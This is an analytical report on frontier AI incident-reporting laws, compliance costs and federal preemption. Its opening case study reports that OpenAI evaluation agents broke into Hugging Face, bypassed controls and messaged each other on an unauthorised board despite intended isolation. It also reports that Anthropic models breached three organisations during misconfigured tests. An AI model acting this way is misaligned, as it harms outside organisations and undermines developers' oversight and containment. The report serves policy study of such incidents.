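- *11 to 13 July:* the agents attack Hugging Face.
- *16 July:* Hugging Face discloses the attack.
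- *20 July:* OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them.
- *26 August:* OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish their reports.

The three accounts agree on the scale of the attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. METR adds that the agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. METR's explanation is that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

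METR and Redwood did their work on site at OpenAI, so the three accounts are not fully independent, and an error in the company's records could appear in all of them. The number of agents is also easier to establish from logs than their reasons for acting, so METR's explanation deserves more caution than its figures.

It is unclear whether any state law required a notice. Only California's was in force, and its deception category was the only one that could apply unless the attack injured someone or caused enormous damage. The agents bypassed OpenAI's controls, but a lawyer could dispute whether they used "deceptive techniques" against the company and whether their behaviour showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The exception for evaluations might not help OpenAI, because it covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and this one tested cyber skills.

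If the attack qualified, California's 15-day reporting period would have run from 20 July to 4 August. New York's rule would have required a notice by 23 July. The EU Code would have required a report of a serious cybersecurity breach by 25 July, if the EU's rules covered the model. California keeps incident reports confidential, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

The interval between incident and public disclosure was longer in Anthropic's case. On 30 July, the company disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations' systems during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, some dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public therefore learned of the earliest incidents about three months or more after they happened.

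In both cases, a shorter legal deadline would have solved only part of the problem. OpenAI took at least a week after the attack to connect it to its own agents, and a reporting deadline that runs from when the developer learns of an incident would not have started before then. The EU Code goes further than the state laws by requiring signatories to look for incidents in outside sources such as media reports, research papers and incident databases. A company watching those sources on 16 July would have had a reason to check its own evaluations that day.

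### What cyber incident reporting shows

American companies faced conflicting deadlines for reporting incidents long before the state AI laws. In *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government* (2023), the Department of Homeland Security counted 52 federal reporting requirements for cyber incidents. Forty-five were already in force across 22 agencies, and the rest were proposals.

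The department recommended a model definition of a reportable incident, a model form, and common procedures for updates. It also recommended a standard deadline of 72 hours after a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, with shorter deadlines allowed in urgent cases. It suggested that agencies study whether companies could report through a single portal, and asked Congress to remove legal obstacles to harmonisation.

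Progress after that was slow. In April 2024 the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, proposed a rule that would give critical infrastructure companies 72 hours to report a major incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The rule would not repeal the other agencies' requirements. CISA had until October 2025 to finish the rule but postponed it to May 2026.

The state AI laws start from a better position because there are three of them instead of 45, they share one definition of an incident, and they require nearly the same facts. New York and Illinois also use the trigger and deadline that the department recommended. California differs on timing, and none of the three has the department's common procedure for updates. Each law has a clause on recognising federal incident rules, but Congress has passed no general AI incident law.

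### Early notice or reliable notice

The main objection to a 72-hour deadline is that the company will not yet understand what happened. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines which assume a finished root cause analysis will produce "premature and unreliable reports". A regulator that receives many such reports could send investigators to the wrong place or stop taking notices seriously.

This objection has little force against New York's and Illinois's rules, which ask for only a few basic facts that a company can usually provide in three days. The exception is the category on deception. To explain why an incident qualifies, the company has to judge whether a model's behaviour shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Experts could disagree about that for weeks, so the notice should describe the behaviour and state that the judgment is provisional.

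California's 15-day deadline would not have given OpenAI enough time for a reliable account either. The detailed reports came on 26 August, 37 days after the discovery on 20 July. A notice on 23 July could have stated that OpenAI's agents had probably attacked Hugging Face and that the company was containing them. Waiting until 4 August would have delayed this warning by 12 days. The notice might then have included some more detail, but probably not a full count of the agents or a tested explanation of their behaviour.

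Early notice lets officials warn other possible victims, tell the company to preserve evidence or ask whether other developers have seen similar behaviour. These steps become less useful with each day of delay. An early notice may contain mistakes, but they can be corrected later if someone has a duty to do so.

Companies may still hesitate to put an uncertain admission in writing. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal is unsure whether this will hold in practice. New York's law preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. The states' exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should also protect a company whose notice turns out to be wrong, if the company was honest about what it did not know.

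The best arrangement is therefore a short notice within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, followed by a compulsory fuller report. The EU Code already has staged reporting, though its first report must contain more than the states' notices. New York and Illinois require the early notice but not the follow-up, and California requires neither. A developer can adopt the full arrangement voluntarily by sending all three states the updates it prepares for the AI Office, after removing anything that concerns only European law.

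Public statistics will not show for some time whether early notices are reliable. California's first annual summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's follows in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. All three will contain anonymised totals, so they may show how many incidents each state reviewed but not how often the first notice was wrong. The states could also publish the share of notices that developers later amended, without identifying anyone.

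## What duplicated and conflicting requirements cost

A developer can send mostly the same incident notice to every authority. Frameworks, model reports and quarterly summaries are longer and differ more between regimes, so adapting them for each regime takes more work. No one seems to have published an estimate of that extra work for frontier developers, although opponents of state AI laws often quote large figures.

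### Where the costs arise

| Cost | What one more regime adds | Does sharing drafts reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Another version of the same account | Yes, as far as the requirements match |
| Legal review | New definitions, deadlines and grounds for redaction | Partly |
| Testing | Often nothing, because one set of results can support several reports; new tests if the law covers another risk | Yes, if the test records suit every report |
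| Audits | In Illinois, a yearly audit | No |
| State fees | In New York and Illinois, a share of the scheme's running costs | No |
| Safety staff's time | More questions for the people who ran the tests | Partly |
| Security | One more copy of sensitive material outside the company | No |
| Confusion | One more version for readers to reconcile | Yes |

State fees could exceed the cost of drafting reports. As a hypothetical example, if New York's office spent $10 million a year and five developers paid equal shares, each would owe $2 million no matter how short its reports were.

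Using one draft for several regulators can even increase the security risk. The quickest way to satisfy them all is to send every regulator the most detailed version that any of them requires, which puts the most sensitive text in the most places. Governments may not have secure systems to receive it. When the US Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule for AI developers in the Federal Register (2024), it called the information "extremely sensitive" but planned to receive companies' notifications by email. The industry association CCIA (2024) asked for a safer method and an explicit exemption from public records requests.

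Companies can't easily make up for safety staff's lost time by spending more money. They can hire more lawyers, but often only the people who ran a biology test can explain an odd result, and they can't run the next test while answering one regulator's questions. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) add in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that work on catastrophic risks could draw attention away from routine safety problems that affect more people. They wrote for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, and they worry most about small companies. They cite a study in which small companies' profits fell by 12% after Europe's privacy law, compared with less than 5% for large ones. But that comparison fits the state frontier laws poorly, because their most extensive duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

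### Figures from other AI laws

The best-known cost figures concern AI laws in general and reveal little about frontier disclosure.

AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) collects official estimates and recalculates them. AEI is a Washington think tank that generally favours lighter regulation. Most of the paper's figures come from California's privacy rules, for which the state commissioned an economic assessment. The economists estimated that a business would spend 120 hours in the first year assessing the risks of handling personal data, or $6,768 at an average wage of $56.40 an hour. AEI's preferred total for this requirement is $8 billion to $12 billion over ten years. The total is large because AEI assumes that all 52,326 businesses under California's privacy law would have to comply. The frontier laws cover only a few companies and require different documents.

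The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that wants a single federal framework, warns that state AI rules could eliminate between 92,000 and 713,000 US jobs (Crenshaw and Richards, 2025). The Chamber assumed that every state had Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. For the higher figure, it also assumed that the law would reduce productivity by 1%, which a Colorado think tank had projected for that state alone. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) lists Colorado among the states that have since rolled back or narrowed their AI legislation, so the estimates may be based on an outdated version of the law.

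Crenshaw and Richards also estimate that privacy, cybersecurity and automated-decision requirements cost a small business in California nearly $16,000 a year. Their example of an affected business is a coffee shop, not a frontier AI developer.

In the Fortune article *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China*, Richardson and Tanenblatt (2026) write that the start-up PerceptIn budgeted $10,000 to comply with American AI rules but paid more than $344,000 per project. Both work on regulatory risk at the law firm Dentons and argue for a federal law that would override state laws.

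Their figure matches one in Wu and Liu (2023), in *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization*, which concerns driverless vehicles. Wu and Liu were PerceptIn's chief operating officer and chief executive, so they knew its costs at first hand but also had a grievance against its regulators. None of their three examples is American:

- In China, the company spent $300,000 a year on a site for tests and demonstrations.
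- In a European city, it budgeted $10,000 for answering regulators' questions and spent $200,000.
- In Japan, it spent $500,000 over two years, partly on marketing to win officials' confidence.

The $344,000 is an average across the company's projects, so Richardson and Tanenblatt compared it with the budget for a single European pilot and presented both as the cost of American rules. They also report that higher compliance costs can turn a start-up's 13% operating margin into a 7% loss. That result comes from Wu and Liu's simulation of a company with $2 million in revenue, in which they raised fixed compliance costs from $200,000 to $600,000.

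Richardson and Tanenblatt's claim that compliance adds 17% to the cost of AI systems appears to come from Europe too. DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* reports the same percentage from a 2021 study of the EU's planned AI rules. CEPS (2021), which co-wrote the study, complained that critics had misquoted another of its results by claiming that a small business could pay up to €400,000 to comply for one high-risk product. CEPS had estimated €193,000 to €330,000 for setting up a quality management system, plus yearly maintenance, and only a company without such a system would pay the full amount.

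### Estimates for frontier reporting

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal contains the closest thing to an official estimate. It would have required companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or owned a very large computing cluster to notify the department every quarter, then answer its questions about security, model weights and test results within 30 days. The department expected this to take the companies a combined 5,000 hours a year, and thought that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds.

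AEI divides 5,000 hours by 15 companies to get 333 hours per company. With only five companies, the same total would mean 1,000 hours each. The department gave no cost in dollars, but at $100.61 an hour, the wage California's economists used for lawyers, 333 hours would cost about $33,500. That would pay for answering a survey, but not for running the tests, writing a public framework or hiring an auditor.

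CCIA replied that the estimate "vastly underestimates" the work, but gave no figure of its own. Its members include companies that would have had to file, and it wanted reports once or twice a year instead of quarterly.

AEI tried to check the estimate by asking three chatbots to act as compliance officers. For the first year, ChatGPT's answer was 280 hours, Grok's was 380 and Claude's was 1,140. AEI concluded from these answers, and similar ones about California's rules, that official estimates are probably too low. But only one of the three answers is far above 333 hours, and chatbot guesses are weaker evidence than company records of hours worked.

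AEI also quotes Peko Wan, the chief executive of a crypto payments company, who thought the rule could cost each company $570,000 to $815,500 a year. At the lawyers' wage, even the lower figure would pay for more than 5,600 hours of work, more than the department estimated for the whole industry. The true figure could lie between these estimates or outside them. The Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, has found official burden estimates that were too low by up to $270 million or too high by more than 12 million hours.

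*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the AI governance nonprofit The Future Society, estimates that complying with the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the capital needed to build a model, or $70,000 to $1.34 million for a $100 million model. The estimate includes internal and external evaluations, documentation and quality management. It assumes San Francisco salaries, five full-time staff for three months and a second external evaluation after the model fails the first. These assumptions are meant to be cautious, but the final Act and the Code of Practice differ from the draft.

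Both estimates cover a single regime, so neither shows how much a second, third or fourth one adds.

### An invented example with four regimes

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer owes reports under four regimes, and each regime's reports would take 1,000 hours to prepare from scratch. Four teams working separately would need 4,000 hours.

If 70% of the work is common to all four regimes, the developer can do those 700 hours once. It then spends 300 hours on each regime's own requirements, for a total of 1,900 hours. Someone also has to compare the laws and track which passage belongs in which report. If that takes 200 hours, the total is 2,100, a little over half the original.

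If only 20% is common, the shared work takes 200 hours, the separate work 3,200 and the mapping 200. The total is 3,600 hours, a saving of a tenth.

With four regimes, the developer does the common work once instead of four times, which saves those hours three times over, minus the time spent on mapping. The saving grows with the share of common work and the number of regimes. With four regimes, mapping saves time overall once about 7% of the work is common. Mapping takes longer if the laws keep changing. New York's law has not yet taken effect, but a proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would add yearly outside audits, quarterly reports on AI-run research and a senior officer's certification of filings, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*.

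Much of the reporting is probably common to the three states, whose laws closely match and let developers choose the form of most reports. New York's regulator expects summaries on internal use within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, according to the National Law Review. A developer could adopt the same dates in California, and probably in Illinois, and write four summaries a year instead of twelve.

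The EU's requirements overlap less with the states' than the states' do with each other. A more realistic version of the example might assume that the three state reports share 90% of their work, and that finishing them completes half of the EU work. The state reports would then take 1,200 hours, the EU work another 500 and the mapping 200, for a total of 1,900. Making the three state laws identical would save only 200 more hours of drafting, because the developer already avoids most of the repetition.

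The example covers only the preparation of reports, not the Illinois audit or the state fees. It also assumes that the developer can satisfy all four regimes. If complying with one duty meant breaching another, the developer would have to get an exemption, withdraw from one market or risk a fine, and any of these could cost far more than 4,000 hours of work.

### What overlapping rules can achieve

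Repeated reports can expose errors. If a developer tells California that 40 employees can use an unfiltered model and tells New York that 400 can, at least one filing is probably wrong. New York may pass its filing to other authorities, which could notice the difference.

More readers are also more likely to spot a mistake. If each of four regulators had a 30% chance of noticing an error and they worked independently, there would be a 76% chance that at least one noticed it. The real figure would be lower, because regulators may look for the same things or assume that somebody else has checked.

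Shared drafting weakens the first of these checks. An error in the common text will appear in all four reports, so comparing them won't reveal it. A developer that adopts shared drafting should use some of the time saved to check the common text against the original test records.

States can also try different rules. Perault and Ramaswamy want tighter limits on state AI laws, but they quote the Supreme Court calling some state regulation a "feature of our constitutional order" that lets communities live by different standards. From 2028, Illinois will require audits, while California and New York will not under current law. Officials could compare the states to learn whether auditors find problems that published reports miss.

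Because the same few companies operate in all three states, it will be harder to learn whether audits make developers safer. A company that improves its controls for an Illinois auditor will probably improve them everywhere, leaving no unaudited group for comparison. Legislators may not wait for results. Dunne describes a federal discussion draft from June 2026, more than a year before the first Illinois audit is due, that builds on the state laws and requires third-party assessments. The effect of incident deadlines would be easier to test, because officials could compare the notice New York receives within 72 hours with the one California receives within 15 days about the same incident.

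### What harmonising can cost

New York's amendment to the RAISE Act shows how harmonising can weaken a law. The original Act set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations, according to CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025). The amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million and removed the ban on releasing high-risk models.

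The amendment weakened parts of the RAISE Act, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* suggests that it may make it easier for developers to comply in several states. The amendment also broadened the act in one respect, by lowering the threshold for the risks it covers from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

A shared rule can also make a poor standard harder to change. The Commerce Department's proposal and all three state laws use a threshold of 10^26 operations. ITIF, a technology think tank, objected in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) that computing power is a poor measure of risk, because a model trained with less of it could perform better and be more dangerous. It wanted thresholds based on performance instead. If ITIF is right, all three state laws could miss the same dangerous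 models, and any state that corrects its own law will end the uniformity that makes compliance cheaper.

Agreeing on a common standard also takes time. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, warned that most technical standards for the EU AI Act would not be ready until late 2025 or early 2026. Many requirements for high-risk systems were due at the time to apply in August 2026, and a company could need 6 to 12 months to adopt a single standard. Frontier developers could also have too little time to prepare if regulators agreed on a common report form shortly before the first reports were due.

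### Whether the cost is worth paying

Large developers can afford the duplicated work. At $395 an hour, the highest contract rate AEI quotes, 4,000 hours would cost about $1.6 million. That is 0.3% of revenue for a company at the states' $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for any larger one.

But a report isn't useful just because a company can afford it. In the example with 70% common work, each additional regime requires 300 hours of separate work, which costs about $118,500 at the same rate. If the only benefit were a lower chance of an incident causing $1 billion in damage, the extra report would have to reduce that chance by about 1 in 8,400 to pay for itself. Nobody can measure such a small change, so supporters and opponents of the extra report could both cite this calculation as support.

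Keeping better records would help more than refining estimates. Developers could log the hours they spend on each filing, separating work that several regulators require from work that only one requires. Regulators could record how often a filing led them to ask a question, find an error or warn someone. If a filing takes 300 hours a year and no official ever acts on it, the regulator has a good reason to shorten or drop it, even if the company could easily keep sending it.

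## Letting one filing satisfy several regulators

A developer that reuses drafts across regulators writes less but must still file with each of them. It can make fewer filings only if a regulator accepts one made to another body, or if a higher law removes the regulator's power to require one. The three state laws have interoperability provisions that let officials accept compliance with a federal rule. Congress has also considered overriding the state laws, and smaller proposals would have states share reports with each other.

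### How the interoperability provisions work

The provisions follow the same three steps in each state, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026):

1. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter.
2. A developer that wants to rely on the federal rule files a declaration with the state. It can also ignore the offer and keep following the state's own rule.
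3. The state treats the developer as compliant for as long as it follows the federal rule. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also breaks state law.

The third step makes a declaration risky. A single late report to a federal agency could lead to penalties from that agency and from every state where the developer had filed a declaration. And because guidance documents can qualify, a declaration could legally bind a developer to federal advice that is voluntary for everyone else.

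California and New York let developers meet a state requirement by complying with a federal one, but only for incident reports. Illinois also allows this for safety frameworks and audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster does not list quarterly summaries on internal use among the requirements that can be met this way in any of the three states, so a developer would probably have to keep sending those even if an identical federal requirement existed.

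New York also requires that the federal rule be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a guide to the law. A matching deadline is therefore not enough. CISA's proposed 72-hour rule for cyber incidents, for example, would not cover a case in which a model deceived its developer. New York's office must also revoke a designation if the federal rule stops meeting the conditions. A developer that relied on the rule would then have to return to the state's procedure, perhaps in the middle of an incident.

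A developer that relies on a federal rule must still send New York copies of its federal reports, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out.

No state appears to have recognised a federal rule yet. Morrison Foerster described recognition as a future step on 1 September 2026, and Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, wrote in November that the federal proposals had not yet become law. State officials could in principle designate a federal agency's guidance without waiting for Congress, but its reporting requirements would have to be as demanding as the state's own.

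The provisions also help the states defend their laws. Under implied preemption, a court can find that a federal law overrides a state law even if Congress never said so, for example because a company cannot obey both. Morrison Foerster thinks this is less likely where a state already accepts compliance with the federal rule, since the two laws then conflict less.

### A federal rule with a 10-day deadline

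Suppose a federal agency requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 10 days of reasonably believing one has occurred. The rule uses the states' definition of an incident and requires the same facts as the states do, plus an analysis of the cause. A developer forms that belief at 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027.

| Rule | Report due |
|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | Thursday 4 March, 09:00 |
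| Federal, 10 days | Thursday 11 March |
| California, 15 days from discovery | Tuesday 16 March, if the developer "discovered" the incident on 1 March |

California could accept this rule, because its 10-day reporting period is shorter than California's 15 days and its other requirements are at least as demanding. But whether the federal report is due sooner depends on when the 10 days start. If they started only when the developer confirmed the incident, and that took until 9 March, the federal report would be due on 19 March. That is three days after California's deadline if "discovery" means the first reasonable belief, and five days before it if "discovery" means confirmation. An official would have to settle what "discovery" means before deciding which deadline is stricter.

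New York should not accept the rule. The rule is clearly not stricter, since it allows ten days instead of 72 hours. It also doesn't seem "substantially equivalent" overall, though an official might call it that because it requires an analysis that New York's law does not. New York's legislative leaders bargained for 72 hours instead of 15 days, and accepting ten days would give up most of that reduction. The short deadline is also meant to provide early warning, which a better report a week later cannot do. A four-day deadline with fuller contents would be a harder case.

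Illinois has the same deadline as New York and would probably reach the same answer. The federal rule would therefore replace only one of the developer's three state notices.

An official in any of the states would have to judge several other things:

- whether the rule covers every event that the state's does, including deception that injures nobody
- whether it binds smaller frontier developers, which also have to report incidents under the state laws
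- whether somebody must still hear of an imminent danger within 24 hours
- whether the state will see the report, since the federal agency might keep it
- whether anyone enforces the deadline

Choosing the federal rule in California would give the developer an earlier deadline under state law. A report sent on 13 March would meet California's ordinary deadline. If the developer had filed a declaration, the same report would be two days late under the federal rule and would break California law as well.

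### Replacing state law with federal law

Congress could avoid these judgments by displacing the state laws, which lawyers call preemption. The main proposal has changed twice in 2026.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists greater uniformity among their reasons. The draft would have blocked certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that the draft's duties for frontier developers closely followed those in California, New York and Illinois.

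The frontier provisions became a separate bill on 23 July, when three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a rewritten version that would keep stronger state laws in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and Obernolte had not endorsed the changes. None of these proposals is law. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and any bill not passed by then must be reintroduced.

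The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how a single national filing could work. Developers would send incident reports and internal-use summaries to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. State attorneys general could sue developers that broke the law and could opt in to receive the same reports, so developers would only have to file once. But the state offices that receive this information now, such as the one in New York's Department of Financial Services, would depend on their attorney general to pass it on.

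The bill's incident rule would pass the equivalence test in all three states. It has New York's 72-hour deadline and "reasonable belief" trigger, and a 24-hour deadline for imminent danger. It also covers theft of model weights and loss of control even if nobody is hurt. But Section 9 would make the test unnecessary, because it bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting.

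The word "new" could mean only obligations that a state creates after the federal law passes, which would exempt SB 53. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, so the sponsors evidently meant it to reach existing laws. A court might still give more weight to the text than to a summary.

Section 9 also has no delayed start, unlike the federal duties. If Congress had passed the bill on 1 March 2027, the states could have lost their powers that day. The Under Secretary would have had until 28 August to set up the system for receiving incident reports, and developers would have had until March 2028 to publish federal frameworks. For up to six months, a developer might have owed no American authority an incident report unless someone was in imminent danger. Congress could avoid this by keeping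 each state duty in force until the matching federal one begins.

The bill would also change which developers must publish safety frameworks and undergo audits. The state laws require frameworks only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and Illinois requires audits from the same group. The bill would require both from developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. A company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $800 million on AI would therefore lose both duties, while one with $100 million in revenue that had spent $2 billion would gain them. The bill's strictest duties, which include outside reviews of whether safeguards are adequate, would start only at about $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period.

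Preemption of this kind would leave most other AI laws in place. Mondaq (2026) concluded that many differing state laws would remain even under the June draft, since states also regulate companion chatbots, automated decisions and training data. Section 9 of the July bill expressly preserves state laws on age verification, so the conflict Matt Schruers of CCIA described between those laws and privacy rules could continue.

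The Trump administration has tried to restrict state AI laws without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court, and the Federal Trade Commission sought comment in July on a policy statement that treats some of them as impliedly preempted. The privacy group EPIC answered that the commission has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Neither action requires frontier developers to file a federal report, so if they succeeded against the frontier laws, regulators would lose the state filings without a federal replacement.

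### A federal minimum

Trahan's November version would use "floor preemption", overriding state laws only where they protect people less than the federal law does. Lau and colleagues report that it would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors.

Someone would have to decide which law is more protective, and the answer could depend on whether they compared the laws clause by clause or as a whole. The audit in the July federal bill covers only compliance with the framework, so Illinois's audit is wider and would stay in force under a clause-by-clause comparison. But the federal bill would make the very largest developers hire a licensed organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, which Illinois does not require. A court that compared the laws as a whole might therefore decide that the federal one protects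 people more.

It is also unclear whether a state duty that exactly matches the federal one would survive. New York requires quarterly summaries almost identical to those in the July bill. If matching state duties survived, developers would file the same summary twice.

The next table counts confidential filings and audits in 2028 for a large developer that operates in all three states, reports every three months and has one critical safety incident. Any federal law is assumed to have the July bill's reporting duties.

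| Arrangement | Internal-use summaries | Incident notices | Compliance audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws only | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Federal law that leaves state laws in place, with states accepting federal incident reports | 16 | 1, with a copy to New York | 1 or 2 |
| Federal law that displaces state laws | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Federal minimum | 4 to 16 | 1 to 3 | 1 or 2 |

A new federal duty can therefore add filings if the states' interoperability provisions do not cover it. The four extra summaries would take little work to write, since the developer could send everyone the same text, but each would be another copy of sensitive material. The range for a federal minimum is wide because the total depends heavily on what happens to state duties that match the federal one. A clause saying that a federal filing satisfies any state duty with the same content would bring the total close to that of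 full preemption, while still letting states require more.

### Sharing reports between states

States could take a much smaller step without waiting for Congress. Narayan proposed in Lawfare in September 2026 that they use an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel for confidential frontier AI reports. The platform is a natural choice because New York's AI office will be part of a financial regulator.

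Narayan's main reason is that serious risks can appear before a model reaches the public. Most of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were copies of an unreleased research model, running with some of their safeguards switched off for a test. State officials who can read only published model reports might never learn that such a model existed. With a shared channel, they could read New York's confidential reports even if their own state had no frontier AI law.

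California might be able to read New York's files but not send its own incident reports, because California's law does not list other states among the permitted recipients.

Even if New York shared a developer's report with California, the developer would still have to file in California. California's legislature could change this with a short amendment that treats a report received through the channel as filed. Legislators would have to decide who is responsible if New York forwards the report late, or forwards the first version but not the correction.

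Security is the strongest objection. If 20 states joined, a description of a developer's defences against malicious insiders could be held by 20 offices with different rules on public records. The states could reduce this danger by letting officials read a report on the platform without downloading it, and by sharing the most sensitive annexes only on request.

### The European routes to compliance

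The EU makes it easier to prove compliance but does not accept American filings. Article 55 of the AI Act gives developers of models with systemic risk three ways to show that they meet their duties:

- They can rely on the Code of Practice until a harmonised standard is available.
- They can follow a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request.
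- They can show that some other adequate method meets the Act's requirements.

A harmonised standard has the greatest legal effect. A developer that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities initially assume it complies. The presumption applies only to the duties the standard covers. If a standard covered testing but not cybersecurity, the developer would still have to prove that its security was adequate. No such standard appears to exist yet for frontier models, and much of the European standards work has concerned high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring.

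The Code and standards settle what should go in the documents a developer must give the AI Office and how the developer should do the underlying work, but they don't replace those documents. They could still help across borders, because a test done to an international standard needs to be done only once.

CSIS found that the EU's rules are broader than any American state law, so a state would lose less information by accepting an EU filing than the AI Office would by accepting a state one. The interoperability provisions in state laws do not allow EU filings to be accepted, because they recognise only federal rules. The exception is a pending Illinois bill, which would accept the EU's safety rules.

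A developer could still follow one standard in both Illinois and the EU by an indirect route. If a federal agency issued guidance based on an international standard, and the EU adopted the same standard as a harmonised one, Illinois could recognise the guidance for frameworks and audits. This is unlikely to happen soon, because federal, Illinois and EU officials would all have to agree, and the standard would have to cover manipulation and the EU's other wider risks.

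### One national rule or a minimum

Supporters of a single rule mostly cite the cost of dealing with many legislatures. CCIA wants one standard that companies can follow in all 50 states. The Center for Data Innovation's *California's AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right* (2025) argues that SB 53 fragments the national market and makes a bipartisan federal law harder to reach. So far the prediction of fragmentation looks too pessimistic for frontier AI, since New York and Illinois copied most of California's law. The worry about future laws is more reasonable, because each state can amend its own at any time.

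In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a compromise it called "reverse federalism". Congress would write the state laws, including SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315, into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Developers would keep their familiar duties without the duplicates, but states could no longer respond if those duties proved too weak.

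That is the main concern of people who want a minimum. Alan Butler of EPIC wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected at the same debate to a three-year block on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Section 9 of the July bill has no end date, so the bill would be worse on this count. But Fiefia also thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, so he may be closer to the bill's sponsors on frontier models than on children's safety or fraud.

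A federal law with good provisions can still do more harm than good if it takes too much power from the states. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping preemption of state law made it harmful overall.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes the most detailed case against using SB 53 as the national standard. It calls the law a good first step but finds four things missing. The July FRONTIER Act would supply most of them:

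| Missing from SB 53 | What the July bill would add |
|---|---|
| *Verification:* nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their promises | Yearly compliance audits of large developers, and reviews of the largest ones' safeguards at least every six months |
| *Standards:* a company could promise to do almost nothing | Federal regulations that set minimum requirements for frameworks |
| *Updating:* Congress can take years to amend a law | Yearly review of those requirements; officials could raise the size thresholds but not lower them |
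| *Emergency powers:* no official can act quickly on an imminent danger | Power for the Commerce Secretary to suspend or restrict a model |

The third row is only a partial answer because the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover a model that was trained with less than 10^26 operations and turned out to be dangerous. Congress would have to act, and Section 9 would prevent states from covering the model with their own disclosure laws.

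The group's best argument against copying a state law unchanged is that federal law is slower to update. California passes hundreds of bills a year and can correct a weak law fairly soon, while the same text in federal law might stay as it is for a decade. This objection matters much less if the federal law only sets a minimum, since a state could then add an audit or a shorter deadline. The group is also right that the wording of SB 53 would let a company promise almost nothing, although a large developer that published such a framework would invite criticism from customers and legislators.

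The Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing SB 53, *Trust but Verify*, gives a different reason for caution about replacing the state laws soon. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that acting early can entrench bad rules, while acting late can leave people exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws, because it makes companies disclose how they manage risk and gives officials some means of checking. But they think California still needs stronger outside evaluation, enough information on serious incidents and a plan for AI systems that automate AI research.

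Some contributors to the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the filings, so they know the subject well but have a stake in the outcome. Their argument depends on someone using the filings, but not on every state keeping its own filing forever. California has only begun to decide how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports.
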